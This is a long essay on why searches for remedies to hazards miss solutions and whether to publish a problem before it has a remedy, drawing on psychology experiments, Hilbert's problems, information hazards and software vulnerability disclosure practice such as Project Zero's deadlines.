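People can also overestimate how thorough a search was because they don't notice what it left out. In 2021 Gabrielle Adams and three colleagues at the University of Virginia reported that people who try to improve something tend to add to it and overlook what they could remove. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes one of their experiments, in which 94 people had to make a pattern of squares symmetrical. Of these, 73 added squares and 18 removed some.

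That result alone doesn't show that people overlooked anything, since they may have thought of removing squares and preferred to add them. Another experiment tested this with a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants could earn a dollar by making the roof stable, but each brick they added cost them ten cents. The best answer was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar below. Only 40 of 98 people did this. The researchers told another 99 people that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed the block.

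The University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* reports that both groups already knew removal was free and answered correctly when the researchers quizzed them. So the reminder gave them no new information and must have worked by bringing the idea to mind. The share who removed the block rose from 41 to 61 per cent, which suggests that about a third of the people who missed the answer without a reminder would have found it with one.

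Replications of parts of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a successful one by Fillon and colleagues in 2022. Participants in that study proposed 1,155 additions and 297 removals. Such counts are weaker evidence than the Lego experiment that people overlook removing things, because most situations offer far more things to add than to remove.

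Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, suspected that the task setup had encouraged people to add, for example because the instructions always mentioned adding before removing. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, varied that order and found that it made no difference. But they also found less of a preference for adding. Among 55 Swedish and American adults, there was a general preference for adding in the Lego task only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Most of those who simply removed the block were Swedish. On the plainest grid patterns, adults added about as often as they removed.

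This null result is itself the outcome of a small, unsuccessful search for an effect. A study with about 53 people has only a 57 per cent chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Finding nothing therefore favours "no effect" over an effect of that size by only about 2 to 1.

*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. It reports two preregistered studies and analyses answers from 1,339 people, who either made a grid symmetrical or edited a summary of a news article. People added rather than removed in 57 per cent of the answers in one study and 54 per cent in the other, so the overall preference for adding was small. When adding and removing were equally efficient, between 57 and 69 per cent added, depending on the task. When removing was more efficient, between 29 and 50 per cent added.

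That is good news for anyone worried about a blind spot, but I have some reservations. The grid instructions told people that they could switch squares in either direction, which works as a reminder. The researchers also had to discard many unusable answers, and kept only 309 out of 772 in the later grid experiment. Uhler and colleagues also tested two older OpenAI models. GPT-4 added in 71 per cent of its answers and GPT-4o in 96 per cent. GPT-4o added almost as often when its answers were correct, so an AI system may not make up for this human weakness, though newer models may behave differently.

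### What a blind spot does to a search

Benjamin Converse, one of Adams's co-authors, told Science News, "We're missing an entire class of solutions." People who share this habit overlook the same solutions.

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that a hazard has a remedy, and that the remedy is equally likely to involve adding something or removing something. A search has a 0.8 chance of finding a remedy that adds and a 0.4 chance of finding one that removes. When it fails, the possibilities are:

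| What is true | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A remedy exists that adds something | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A remedy exists that removes something | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| No remedy exists | 0.20 | 0.38 |

If someone assumed that the search was equally good at finding remedies that add something and remedies that remove something, they would put the probability that no remedy exists at 0.56. But the most likely case is that a remedy exists and would remove something. More searches of the same kind would be slow to find it, so it would be better to ask someone to list everything that could be stopped, withdrawn or dismantled.

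The history of hazards only partly supports applying this finding to real remedies. Much of the ozone problem went away because companies gave up products or stopped leaks, neither of which requires a new chemical. But the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria recommended in the same paper that nobody make them. Refraining is also not strictly removal, since there is nothing to remove. In these experiments, people overlook changes that would leave less than there was before, and nobody has tested whether they also overlook the option of leaving things as they are.

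People may also search badly because they expect to find nothing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one display in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 per cent. If we ignore false alarms, a report of "no tool" was about 14 times as likely when the tool was absent as when it was present in the first case, but only about 3 times as likely in the second.

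A researcher who is nearly sure that no remedy exists could make the same mistake by dropping each idea after a quick look. The failure to find a remedy would then seem to confirm the pessimism that helped cause it. This is one reason to ask what researchers expected before counting their failure as evidence.

### Holding off on proposals

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* introduced new readers to old advice from Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. Yudkowsky took it from a book by Robyn Dawes. The advice is that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as it can before anyone suggests a solution. Otherwise people start arguing about the first suggestions, grow attached to their own and stop looking for better ones.

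Dawes illustrates this with a role-playing exercise. Three workers of different ability take turns at three jobs on an assembly line. An efficiency expert says that output would rise by 20 per cent if each worker stayed at the job that suited them best. The most able worker hates the idea because it would be boring. Groups left to themselves soon start arguing about productivity and boredom. Groups told to hold off proposing solutions are much more likely to notice that the two abler workers could take turns at two of the jobs while the third stays at the easiest one, which raises output by 19 per cent.

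Maier did use versions of the exercise for years. In 1962 he and Allen Solem reported that groups reached such compromises more often if they had to explore the problem before choosing a solution. Some of his other studies support the advice less directly, because they compared trained discussion leaders with untrained ones, and the training covered much more than when to make proposals. In another experiment, Maier and Richard Hoffman let groups settle on a solution and then asked for a second one, which tended to be better. So a group that has already started proposing solutions can still find a better one if it is made to continue.

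The popular account goes further than this evidence in its claims about hard problems. Yudkowsky writes that the tendency gets worse as problems get harder, and Dawes says he found Maier's rule particularly useful for very tough problems. But Dawes was describing groups he had led, and he admits he had no objective way to judge how well they did. Maier's groups worked on a problem with a good solution that the experimenters knew. Nobody in these experiments faced a problem that might have no solution.

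The assembly-line exercise is also designed to favour discussion. Each participant gets a separate sheet describing their character, so the group has to pool what its members know before it can see the compromise. Later psychologists studied this situation more carefully with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best choice becomes clear only if members combine facts they hold separately. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt report four experiments of this kind. People who learned the others' preferences at the outset paid less attention to later facts and made worse decisions. These better-controlled experiments support Maier's explanation.

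Whether the advice suits an open problem depends on whether anyone already has the missing knowledge. If a virologist, an engineer and a lawyer each know something the others need, they should share it before defending their favourite plans. If nobody has the missing knowledge, they may have to propose something and watch it fail. Wu's researcher, for example, could learn how hard her problem was only by working on particular approaches. People lose almost nothing by holding off for an afternoon, but if they held off for five years, they would miss what they could learn from those failures.

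### Doubting the problem because of the solution

The people in the experiments described so far wanted a solution. In real disputes, some people dislike the proposed solution, and this can affect whether they believe the problem exists. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper of that name.

In their best-known experiment, American Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in this century. Some then read about a policy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others read about a free-market policy. Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those who read about regulation agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

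Campbell and Kay also found the effect on the other side of politics. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The size of the climate effect is uncertain. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so each of the Republican percentages comes from a few dozen people at most, and a difference of 33 points could easily be 20 or 45 in a larger sample. The direction is plausible, and it would be a mistake by the probabilistic standard. How much the planet will warm does not depend on which policy someone mentions next, so the likelihood ratio should be about 1. (A reader might suspect that people who want regulation exaggerate the danger. That could justify some doubt, but here everyone read the same scientific statement.)

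People may therefore doubt a hazard more when its only known remedy is a ban than when it has a remedy they welcome, even if the evidence is equally good. Scientists could react this way too, if the ban would end their research. Kate Adamala did the opposite and gave up her mirror life project, but we can't tell from one well-known case how often scientists do that.

Campbell and Kay did not test how people react when they hear of no remedy at all. Their participants always had some policy to like or dislike.

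### Threats with and without an effective response

Research on health campaigns is more directly relevant. Fear appeals, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, are messages meant to change behaviour by presenting a threat. Psychologists have long suspected that these messages work only if they also give people something effective to do, and that otherwise people cope with the fear by denying the danger or not thinking about it.

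In an early experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones (1965) gave students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others, which urged them to get vaccinated. Only 3 per cent of the students who received just this message got the injection, compared with 28 per cent of those whose booklet also included a campus map and helped them plan a time to go. More frightening pictures changed what the students said about tetanus but not how many got vaccinated. Students who received the plan without any frightening message didn't get vaccinated either, so some fear was necessary.

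Two reviews of the later research disagree about what happens when a message offers no effective response.

| | Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) | Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Six experiments | 248 samples from 127 papers, with over 27,000 people |
| Outcome | Behaviour only | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour |
| Effect of the threat with an effective response | 0.31 | 0.43 |
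| Effect of the threat without one | None that they could detect | 0.21 |

The effects are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.21 means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 58 per cent of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.43 means higher than 67 per cent.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters and his colleagues deliberately limited their review to experiments that varied the threat and the effectiveness of the response independently, and that measured what people did afterwards. They concluded that threatening messages are useful only to people who have an effective response and feel able to carry it out. Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues accepted many more study designs. They agreed that an effective response makes a message work better, but found that frightening messages without one still had some effect, and they identified no circumstances in which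 such messages backfired.

Peters and colleagues use the better measure, behavior, since people who say they intend to change often don't. But their conclusion about messages without an effective response is based on six experiments that found no effect. So few experiments could easily miss an effect of 0.21, so they are weak evidence that there is none. Tannenbaum and colleagues have plenty of data, but many of the messages they classed as "without a response" just didn't mention one. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung, for example, already knows that quitting would help.

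For this reason, both reviews could be right. Leaving out advice people already have may do little harm, while telling them nothing works may do a lot. The second case is the one that matters for a hazard without a remedy, but hardly any of these experiments include it. It would be hard to justify telling volunteers that they face a serious disease and can do nothing about it.

A warning about a problem with no known remedy may still give people something useful to do. People who hear about mirror bacteria can support limits on making them or pay for research on detection. A vaccination plan made a warning more useful to the students at Yale, and whether these actions would do the same for the public is relevant to the decision to publish a warning.

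### From students to experts

Most of these participants, like those paid a dollar for the Lego task, spent a few minutes on a problem that did not matter to them. Specialists who work on a grave risk have years, colleagues who criticise their ideas and strong reasons to get the answer right, so it would be careless to assume that they overlook as much as the participants did.

Training doesn't remove these weaknesses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it, though they were much better than untrained people at finding nodules. Wolfe and other colleagues also found that newly trained airport screeners missed more weapons when weapons were rare, just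 as the volunteers had missed more tools when tools were rare.

Chess gives the closest parallel to a search for a better remedy. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed skilled players a position with a familiar way to win in five moves and a less familiar way to win in three. Players who spotted the familiar win said they were looking for a quicker one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar win. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, players of similar skill found the quicker one. In related work, the strongest players were less likely to get stuck on a familiar solution, so expertise helps, but only at a very high level.

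All of these tasks still last minutes, and someone always knows the answer, so the experimenters can tell when a player has missed a win or a radiologist has missed a gorilla. With a real hazard, nobody can count the remedies that experts have overlooked, because nobody knows what they are. The unit distance problem is a rare case in which we later learned what experts had overlooked. The mathematicians who kept trying to prove Erdős's conjecture seem to have made the chess players' mistake on a much larger scale, though we can't tell from one case how common that mistake is.

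The experiments therefore justify some allowance for blind spots, but we can't determine its size from them. The allowance matters most for the searches that look most thorough. Suppose the probability that a remedy exists was 0.8 at the start, and a search seemed to have a 0.95 chance of finding one if it existed. The search's failure would lower the probability that a remedy exists to 0.17. If blind spots had reduced the search's chance of finding an existing remedy to 0.8, that probability should fall only to 0.44. The same proportional reduction makes almost no difference for a casual search with a 0.05 chance of finding an existing remedy.

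## Whether to publish a problem before it has a solution

If the people looking for a remedy have missed it because of their own blind spots, others might find it, but only if someone tells them about the problem. But many managers tell their staff not to bring them a problem without a solution, and people who raise an alarm in public are often asked what they would do instead.

### The rule and its reasons

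In an hour, one person can raise a worry that takes a team a month to check, and most worries come to nothing. Asking for a solution helps screen out the weak ones, because people who have tried to solve a problem usually understand it better.

Suppose a safety agency receives 200 warnings a year, 10 of them genuine, and has time to investigate 20. If it picks at random, it will find one genuine hazard on average. If it picks only from the 40 warnings that come with a proposed remedy, and 6 of those are genuine, it will find three on average. This rule triples the number of genuine hazards the agency finds, but it also discards, unread, the four that have no proposed remedy. After a few years, every hazard the agency had confirmed under this rule would have come with a proposed remedy, and someone reading its files could wrongly conclude that all genuine hazards do.

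A better requirement would be evidence that the hazard is real and an account of how the author has looked for a remedy. Both take enough work to deter idle complaints, and an author can supply them even if no remedy exists. The value of the warning then depends on how serious the problem is and whether readers already know about it. Telling tenants that rents are high adds nothing, but a warning in 1974 that hairspray could damage the ozone layer was news to almost everyone.

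In *Criticism is overrated*, the physicist Michael Nielsen makes the milder complaint that many people overuse criticism, though he grants that others underuse it. A reader replied with an example of good criticism, a paper by Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson that identifies a weakness common to all previous attempts to prove that P and NP differ. The paper does not solve the problem, but it can save readers from spending years on a method that cannot work.

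Another reason for the rule is that a policy can only be bad compared with some other policy. Showing that corruption does harm, for example, is not enough, because stricter enforcement might do more harm. A critic who wants a policy changed should therefore point to at least one change that looks like an improvement, even without knowing the best policy.

This does not apply to claims of fact. Someone can show that π is not 22/7 without supplying the correct fraction, and no such fraction exists because π is irrational. Similarly, whether a gas destroys ozone does not depend on whether anyone has a substitute. Many warnings combine a claim of fact with a recommendation, as in "this is dangerous, so stop doing it". Showing the danger takes evidence, while justifying the recommendation requires comparing stopping with carrying on. A weak case for stopping does not make the danger less real.

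The remaining worry is that alarming people without offering a remedy may paralyse them. This may be true, since research on fear appeals has hardly tested the effect of telling people that nothing will work. Disaster researchers such as Enrico Quarantelli found that people seldom panic in fires and earthquakes, but people in a fire can usually do something. The worry is strongest for a warning broadcast to everyone and much weaker for a technical paper, because many of its readers can look for a remedy.

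### What a clear statement makes possible

Besides recruiting searchers, publishing a problem forces its author to say what would solve it. In *State the Problem Before Describing the Solution*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that authors should state the exact conditions a solution must meet before they present one. He wrote that authors in his field typically described a problem informally, presented their solution, and then proved that it had certain properties. They often stated those properties in terms of the solution itself, which left it unclear what problem they had solved and made rival solutions hard to compare.

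Suppose two programs share a printer and must never use it at the same time. A system that never lets either of them print meets this condition. A designer who writes down the conditions first is more likely to notice that another is missing: every program that asks for the printer must eventually get it. Lamport says that by writing down the conditions first, he several times found that a "correct" algorithm did not do what he wanted.

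His rule was for authors who already had a solution, but it is at least as useful to those who have none. If an author warns that a disease has no "adequate" treatment, one reader may look for a cure and another for a way to halve the death rate, and neither will know whether they have succeeded. Maier's advice to discuss a problem before proposing solutions also assumes that somebody has described it.

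Publishing an unsolved problem can lead others to solve it. The most famous list of such problems came from the German mathematician David Hilbert, who presented ten in a lecture on the future of mathematics at a Paris congress in August 1900 and printed 23. For many of them, he contributed only an explanation of what he wanted and why it mattered. His student Max Dehn solved one within months. Others took most of the century, and mathematicians who solved one became famous for it.

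Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² + y² = z², has a solution in whole numbers. His wording assumed that such a procedure existed. Nobody could have proved otherwise in 1900, because mathematicians had no exact definition of a procedure until Turing and others supplied one in the 1930s. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that such equations can represent any computer program. A procedure that worked for all of them would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

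People looking for Hilbert's procedure could then stop. Hilbert would have accepted this outcome, since he said in the same lecture that a proof of impossibility also settles a problem. If he had waited for a method before publishing the problem, he would never have published it.

The list is weaker evidence that publishing a problem speeds up its solution. Hilbert was already one of the most respected mathematicians, and he chose some problems that others already cared about, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knows how quickly mathematicians would have solved the listed problems without his lecture. He also did not always follow what became Lamport's rule. His sixth problem is to treat physics axiomatically, like geometry, and people still disagree about what would count as solving it.

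### Solutions that arrive without a problem

Stating a problem exactly may lead people to overlook solutions outside the area the statement points to. Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, argue that people often discover a need and its solution together, without formulating a problem first. They picture needs and solutions as two landscapes, and call a link between a point on each "viable" if meeting the need is worth at least what the solution costs.

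Their main example is the rolling suitcase. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was waiting at customs when he saw a worker easily rolling a heavy machine on a wheeled platform. He told his wife that luggage needed the same thing, and at work he put wheels from a trunk on a suitcase. He had not formulated the problem, but he was certainly aware of it, because he was carrying two heavy suitcases at the time.

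If a firm asks for a cheaper way to make a chemical it uses in its factory, it will get proposals for making the chemical, whereas if it asks people to re-examine the whole process, someone may find a way to do without the chemical. Similarly, the problem statement "find a gas to replace CFCs" excludes most of the methods that eventually replaced them.

A problem statement can also leave out facts that nobody knew were important. Von Hippel and von Krogh describe a study of two new machines that outside firms built to fixed specifications. Both failed repeatedly in the factory, mostly because the specifications lacked information about the conditions there. Some problems may have no acceptable statement, because people want incompatible things. Motorbike riders in a national forest and people who go there for quiet will not agree on what would solve the noise problem.

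Von Hippel and von Krogh admit they have only illustrative examples, and some of the evidence they cite supports publishing problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied InnoCentive, a company that posts its clients' technical problems online and offers rewards for solutions. Outsiders with varied expertise easily solved many problems that had defeated the clients' own staff. They could do so only because somebody had written the problems down.

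They also expect that formulating the problem first may work better when technical, organisational or time constraints leave few needs worth pairing with a solution. A grave risk with a deadline often comes with such constraints. Waiting for someone to find a remedy by chance is reasonable for suitcases because people can keep carrying them in the meantime.

AZT shows how the two ways of finding solutions work together. The drug already existed when AIDS appeared, but nobody could use it against HIV until people knew about the disease and tested existing compounds. If solutions to other hazards also already exist but are unused, people who know of one will recognise it as a solution only if they have heard of the need. An author can help by publishing the need as well as the technical problem, for example "people must be able to clean circuit boards" alongside "find a harmless solvent".

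### Knowledge that helps the wrong people

Some problems are dangerous to state, because a person who learns of a hazard may cause it. In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this danger an information hazard, which he defined as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using uranium fission to power a bomb. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where the information is already public but pointing it out makes someone more likely to use it.

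An author who leaves out every technical detail can still do harm. In a 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, said that his side had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

A simple calculation shows when publishing is worth that risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will set off a disaster, and a 5 per cent chance that researchers will have a remedy in time. The chance of an unremedied disaster is

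0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

Publishing brings in more researchers and raises the chance of a remedy to 25 per cent, but it also gives some people the idea of causing the disaster. If the chance that somebody causes it rises to 12 per cent, the chance of a disaster without a remedy is 0.12 × 0.75, or 0.09, and publishing is slightly better than silence. If the chance that somebody causes it rises to 15 per cent, the result is about 0.11, and silence is better. The two options are equal at about 12.7 per cent. Publication does not affect the chance of an asteroid impact, so any improvement it brings to the search for a remedy is a reason to publish.

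Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the calculation shows what an author needs to compare. Attracting many new searchers doesn't justify publication if they are unlikely to find anything. If the people who might cause harm already know about the problem, the fact that it is frightening is not enough reason to keep it secret.

Secrecy can also fail. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish measurements of how many neutrons uranium releases when it splits, because the results would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Joliot-Curie's team published them anyway in March and April. Within days of the April paper, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium. By 1940 physicists in the United States had begun to hold back such papers.

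Keeping quiet about a danger works best before anyone expects to hear about it, because after that the silence is itself evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed from foreign journals that well-known researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He reasoned that open research would have produced papers, and he saw no other good reason for so many active scientists to stop publishing at once.

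### When to tell only some people, or to wait

An author has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. If the information that helps people protect themselves is different from the information that helps an attacker, the author can publish only the protective information. If a few specialists can do most of the useful work, it makes sense to tell them first, though a small group of people with the same training may overlook the same things.

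Delaying publication helps only if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as the release of a vaccine, and if nobody else is likely to discover and publish the danger first. If no remedy is in sight, waiting for a solution could mean waiting forever. The author can still set a date to reconsider and write down what would change the decision.

If several authors know about the danger, they should also decide together whether to publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2016 paper on what they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories discover the same danger and publishing it would be a mistake, but each has an independent 20 per cent chance of misjudging this. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 67 per cent. If they follow a majority vote, the chance of publication is about 6 per cent.

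### Deadlines in software security

People who look for security flaws in software make these decisions every week. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a patch is an update that removes it. Usually only the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) can issue a patch, so researchers who find a vulnerability report it privately and then decide how long to keep it secret.

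Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. It now sets a deadline instead of letting vendors choose when to publish, as its researchers had done for more than a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under the old approach, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so withholding them did not keep users safe.

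| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch within 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| No patch is likely soon | At 90 days |
| The vendor commits to a patch within 14 days after the deadline | After a short extension, and by day 120 at the latest |
| The vendor says it cannot or will not fix the flaw | When it says so |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | The team sets a deadline of 7 days instead of 90 |

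From February 2015, when the extension became available, to July 2025, the policy covered 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. The team says one vendor now responds 40 per cent faster than it used to. That is encouraging, but there is no comparison group, and the vendor might have improved without the policy.

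Project Zero argues that publishing these few unfixed flaws helps attackers little in the short term. One flaw is usually just part of a working attack, anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw to use, and a patch usually arrives soon. This argument is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, but none of these reasons applies to a hazard that one person could cause without much further work and for which no remedy is coming.

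Project Zero has made exceptions for a few flaws. In 2017 it discovered Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Processor makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to work on the fixes, so Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing. The companies had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out much of what was wrong, so publication came six days early. Manufacturers never found a complete fix for Spectre that didn't significantly slow existing processors, and researchers have continued to find variants.

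### Announcing that a flaw exists

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing the vendor's name, the affected product, and the report and deadline dates within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), announcing this as a trial, explains that a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer sends out the update. With early notice, those manufacturers know to expect a patch and can ask about it. According to Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the trial was still running in November 2026. By then the list included flaws reported to Apple on 30 October.

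Willis says the announcements will not help attackers because they contain no technical details. A programmer commenting on the announcement in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) disagrees. A small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security. Once attackers know that one of these changes fixes a flaw, they can examine them all and try to build an attack before users update. Project Zero itself regards a public change to the code as roughly equivalent to disclosure, so the objection is strong for small open-source projects. It is weaker for large products with thousands of changes.

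In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) likes the extra pressure on vendors but worries that people may panic if they cannot tell how severe a flaw is. He adds that Google benefits when its announcements reduce confidence in competitors' products. This conflict of interest is a good reason for a fixed rule, which leaves Google less room to choose which companies to embarrass.

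In a similar notice for a grave hazard, researchers could name the field, say when details will follow, and ask specialists to get in touch. But the notice would often reveal more than Project Zero's do. Everyone assumes that complex software contains flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that there is one more. When a hazard is of a new kind, its existence may be the most dangerous thing to publish.

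### Does disclosure speed up the remedy?

Deadlines make sense only if publication, or the prospect of it, makes somebody work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the website SecurityFocus. They estimate that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If 137 per cent refers to the rate at which patches appear, and that rate is steady, these figures imply that patching takes about 50 days on average for an undisclosed flaw and 21 for a disclosed one.

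The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate because people do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data from the same research team and found that vendors took longer to patch publicly known flaws than privately reported ones. One explanation is that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors patch those first.

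The reanalysis then adjusts for severity and other differences with a Cox model, which estimates how each feature of a flaw changes the rate at which patches arrive. It finds that patches for privately reported flaws take about 35 per cent longer on average, or 63 per cent in a later version. Both versions fit the data poorly.

That conclusion also seems to have the wrong sign. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and private reports have a positive coefficient on average here. If The Shape of Code describes the variables correctly, the 35 per cent is how much faster patches arrived for private reports. By the same formula, patches arrived much faster for private reports in 2001 but more slowly in 2003. So Arora and colleagues' estimate is evidence that disclosure speeds up patching, but its size depends a lot on the choice of model, and the data are more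 than twenty years old.

A later analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute covers 473 flaws with publicly known attacks. It found that publishing attack code before a patch exists gives criminals a head start and does not make companies fix the problem more urgently, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This need not contradict Arora and colleagues, who measured how quickly vendors write patches after the public learns of a flaw. Publishing a working attack is much more dangerous than publishing a description, and companies can't install a patch until a vendor writes one. The sample includes only flaws that people exploited, so we can't tell from it how many disclosures did no harm.

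All of these studies concern flaws that a vendor could probably fix. Disclosure can hurry a company that has put off the work, as the prospect of regulation hurried the makers of CFCs. It is much less clear that disclosure helps when nobody is responsible for the problem or knows how to start.

### Questions for an author without a remedy

In 2018 the security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts drew attention to flaws in some of Medtronic's older insulin pumps. Someone nearby with the right equipment could command a pump to give too much insulin or none, and Medtronic could not adequately fix this with a software update. An author with a problem like this can work through four questions before publishing.

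Patients who know about the danger could ask for a different pump, and doctors and regulators could help them get one. An attacker would gain too, but mainly from the exact radio commands, which patients don't need. It is therefore sensible to publish the model numbers and the danger but withhold the commands. Rios and Butts later built a phone app that could send a lethal dose. In June 2019 they demonstrated it to officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which let the officials see how serious the danger was without making the app public. Later that month the agency issued a public warning, and Medtronic offered replacements to the roughly 4,000 American patients it had identified.

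An author who publishes a problem without a solution should say who looked for one, for how long, what kinds of remedy they considered and whether they expected to succeed. Readers can estimate how likely a search was to find a remedy from "Three of us spent a month on it and tried only software changes", but not from "It can't be fixed". Medtronic knew its pumps better than anyone, so its failure to find a software fix was strong evidence that no update would work, but it was no evidence against replacing the pumps.

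*What would count as a solution?* For the pumps, a solution must prevent strangers from changing the dose, let the patient still change it, and never leave the patient without insulin. If the author leaves out the last condition, switching the pump off counts as a solution. Naming the underlying need, a safe supply of insulin, also helps because someone may know another way to meet it.

An author who says what should wait in the meantime is proposing a policy, and has to show that it beats carrying on. Patients could not stop using their pumps, because going without insulin would have been far more dangerous than the small chance of an attack. But giving the affected models to new patients could wait, since safer ones were available. If the next step might be catastrophic and irreversible, whoever wants to take it should bear the burden of proof.

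Asking others to wait is no use if they won't. A commenter in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, an online discussion of AI risk, doubts that even a consensus would produce more than a tiny "speed bump" in AI development, a delay too short to solve the problems people worry about. The commenter may be right, but a short delay can still be valuable if it lets people finish a particular piece of work, such as testing a safeguard or replacing 4,000 pumps. An author who asks for a delay should say what that work is and how long it will take.
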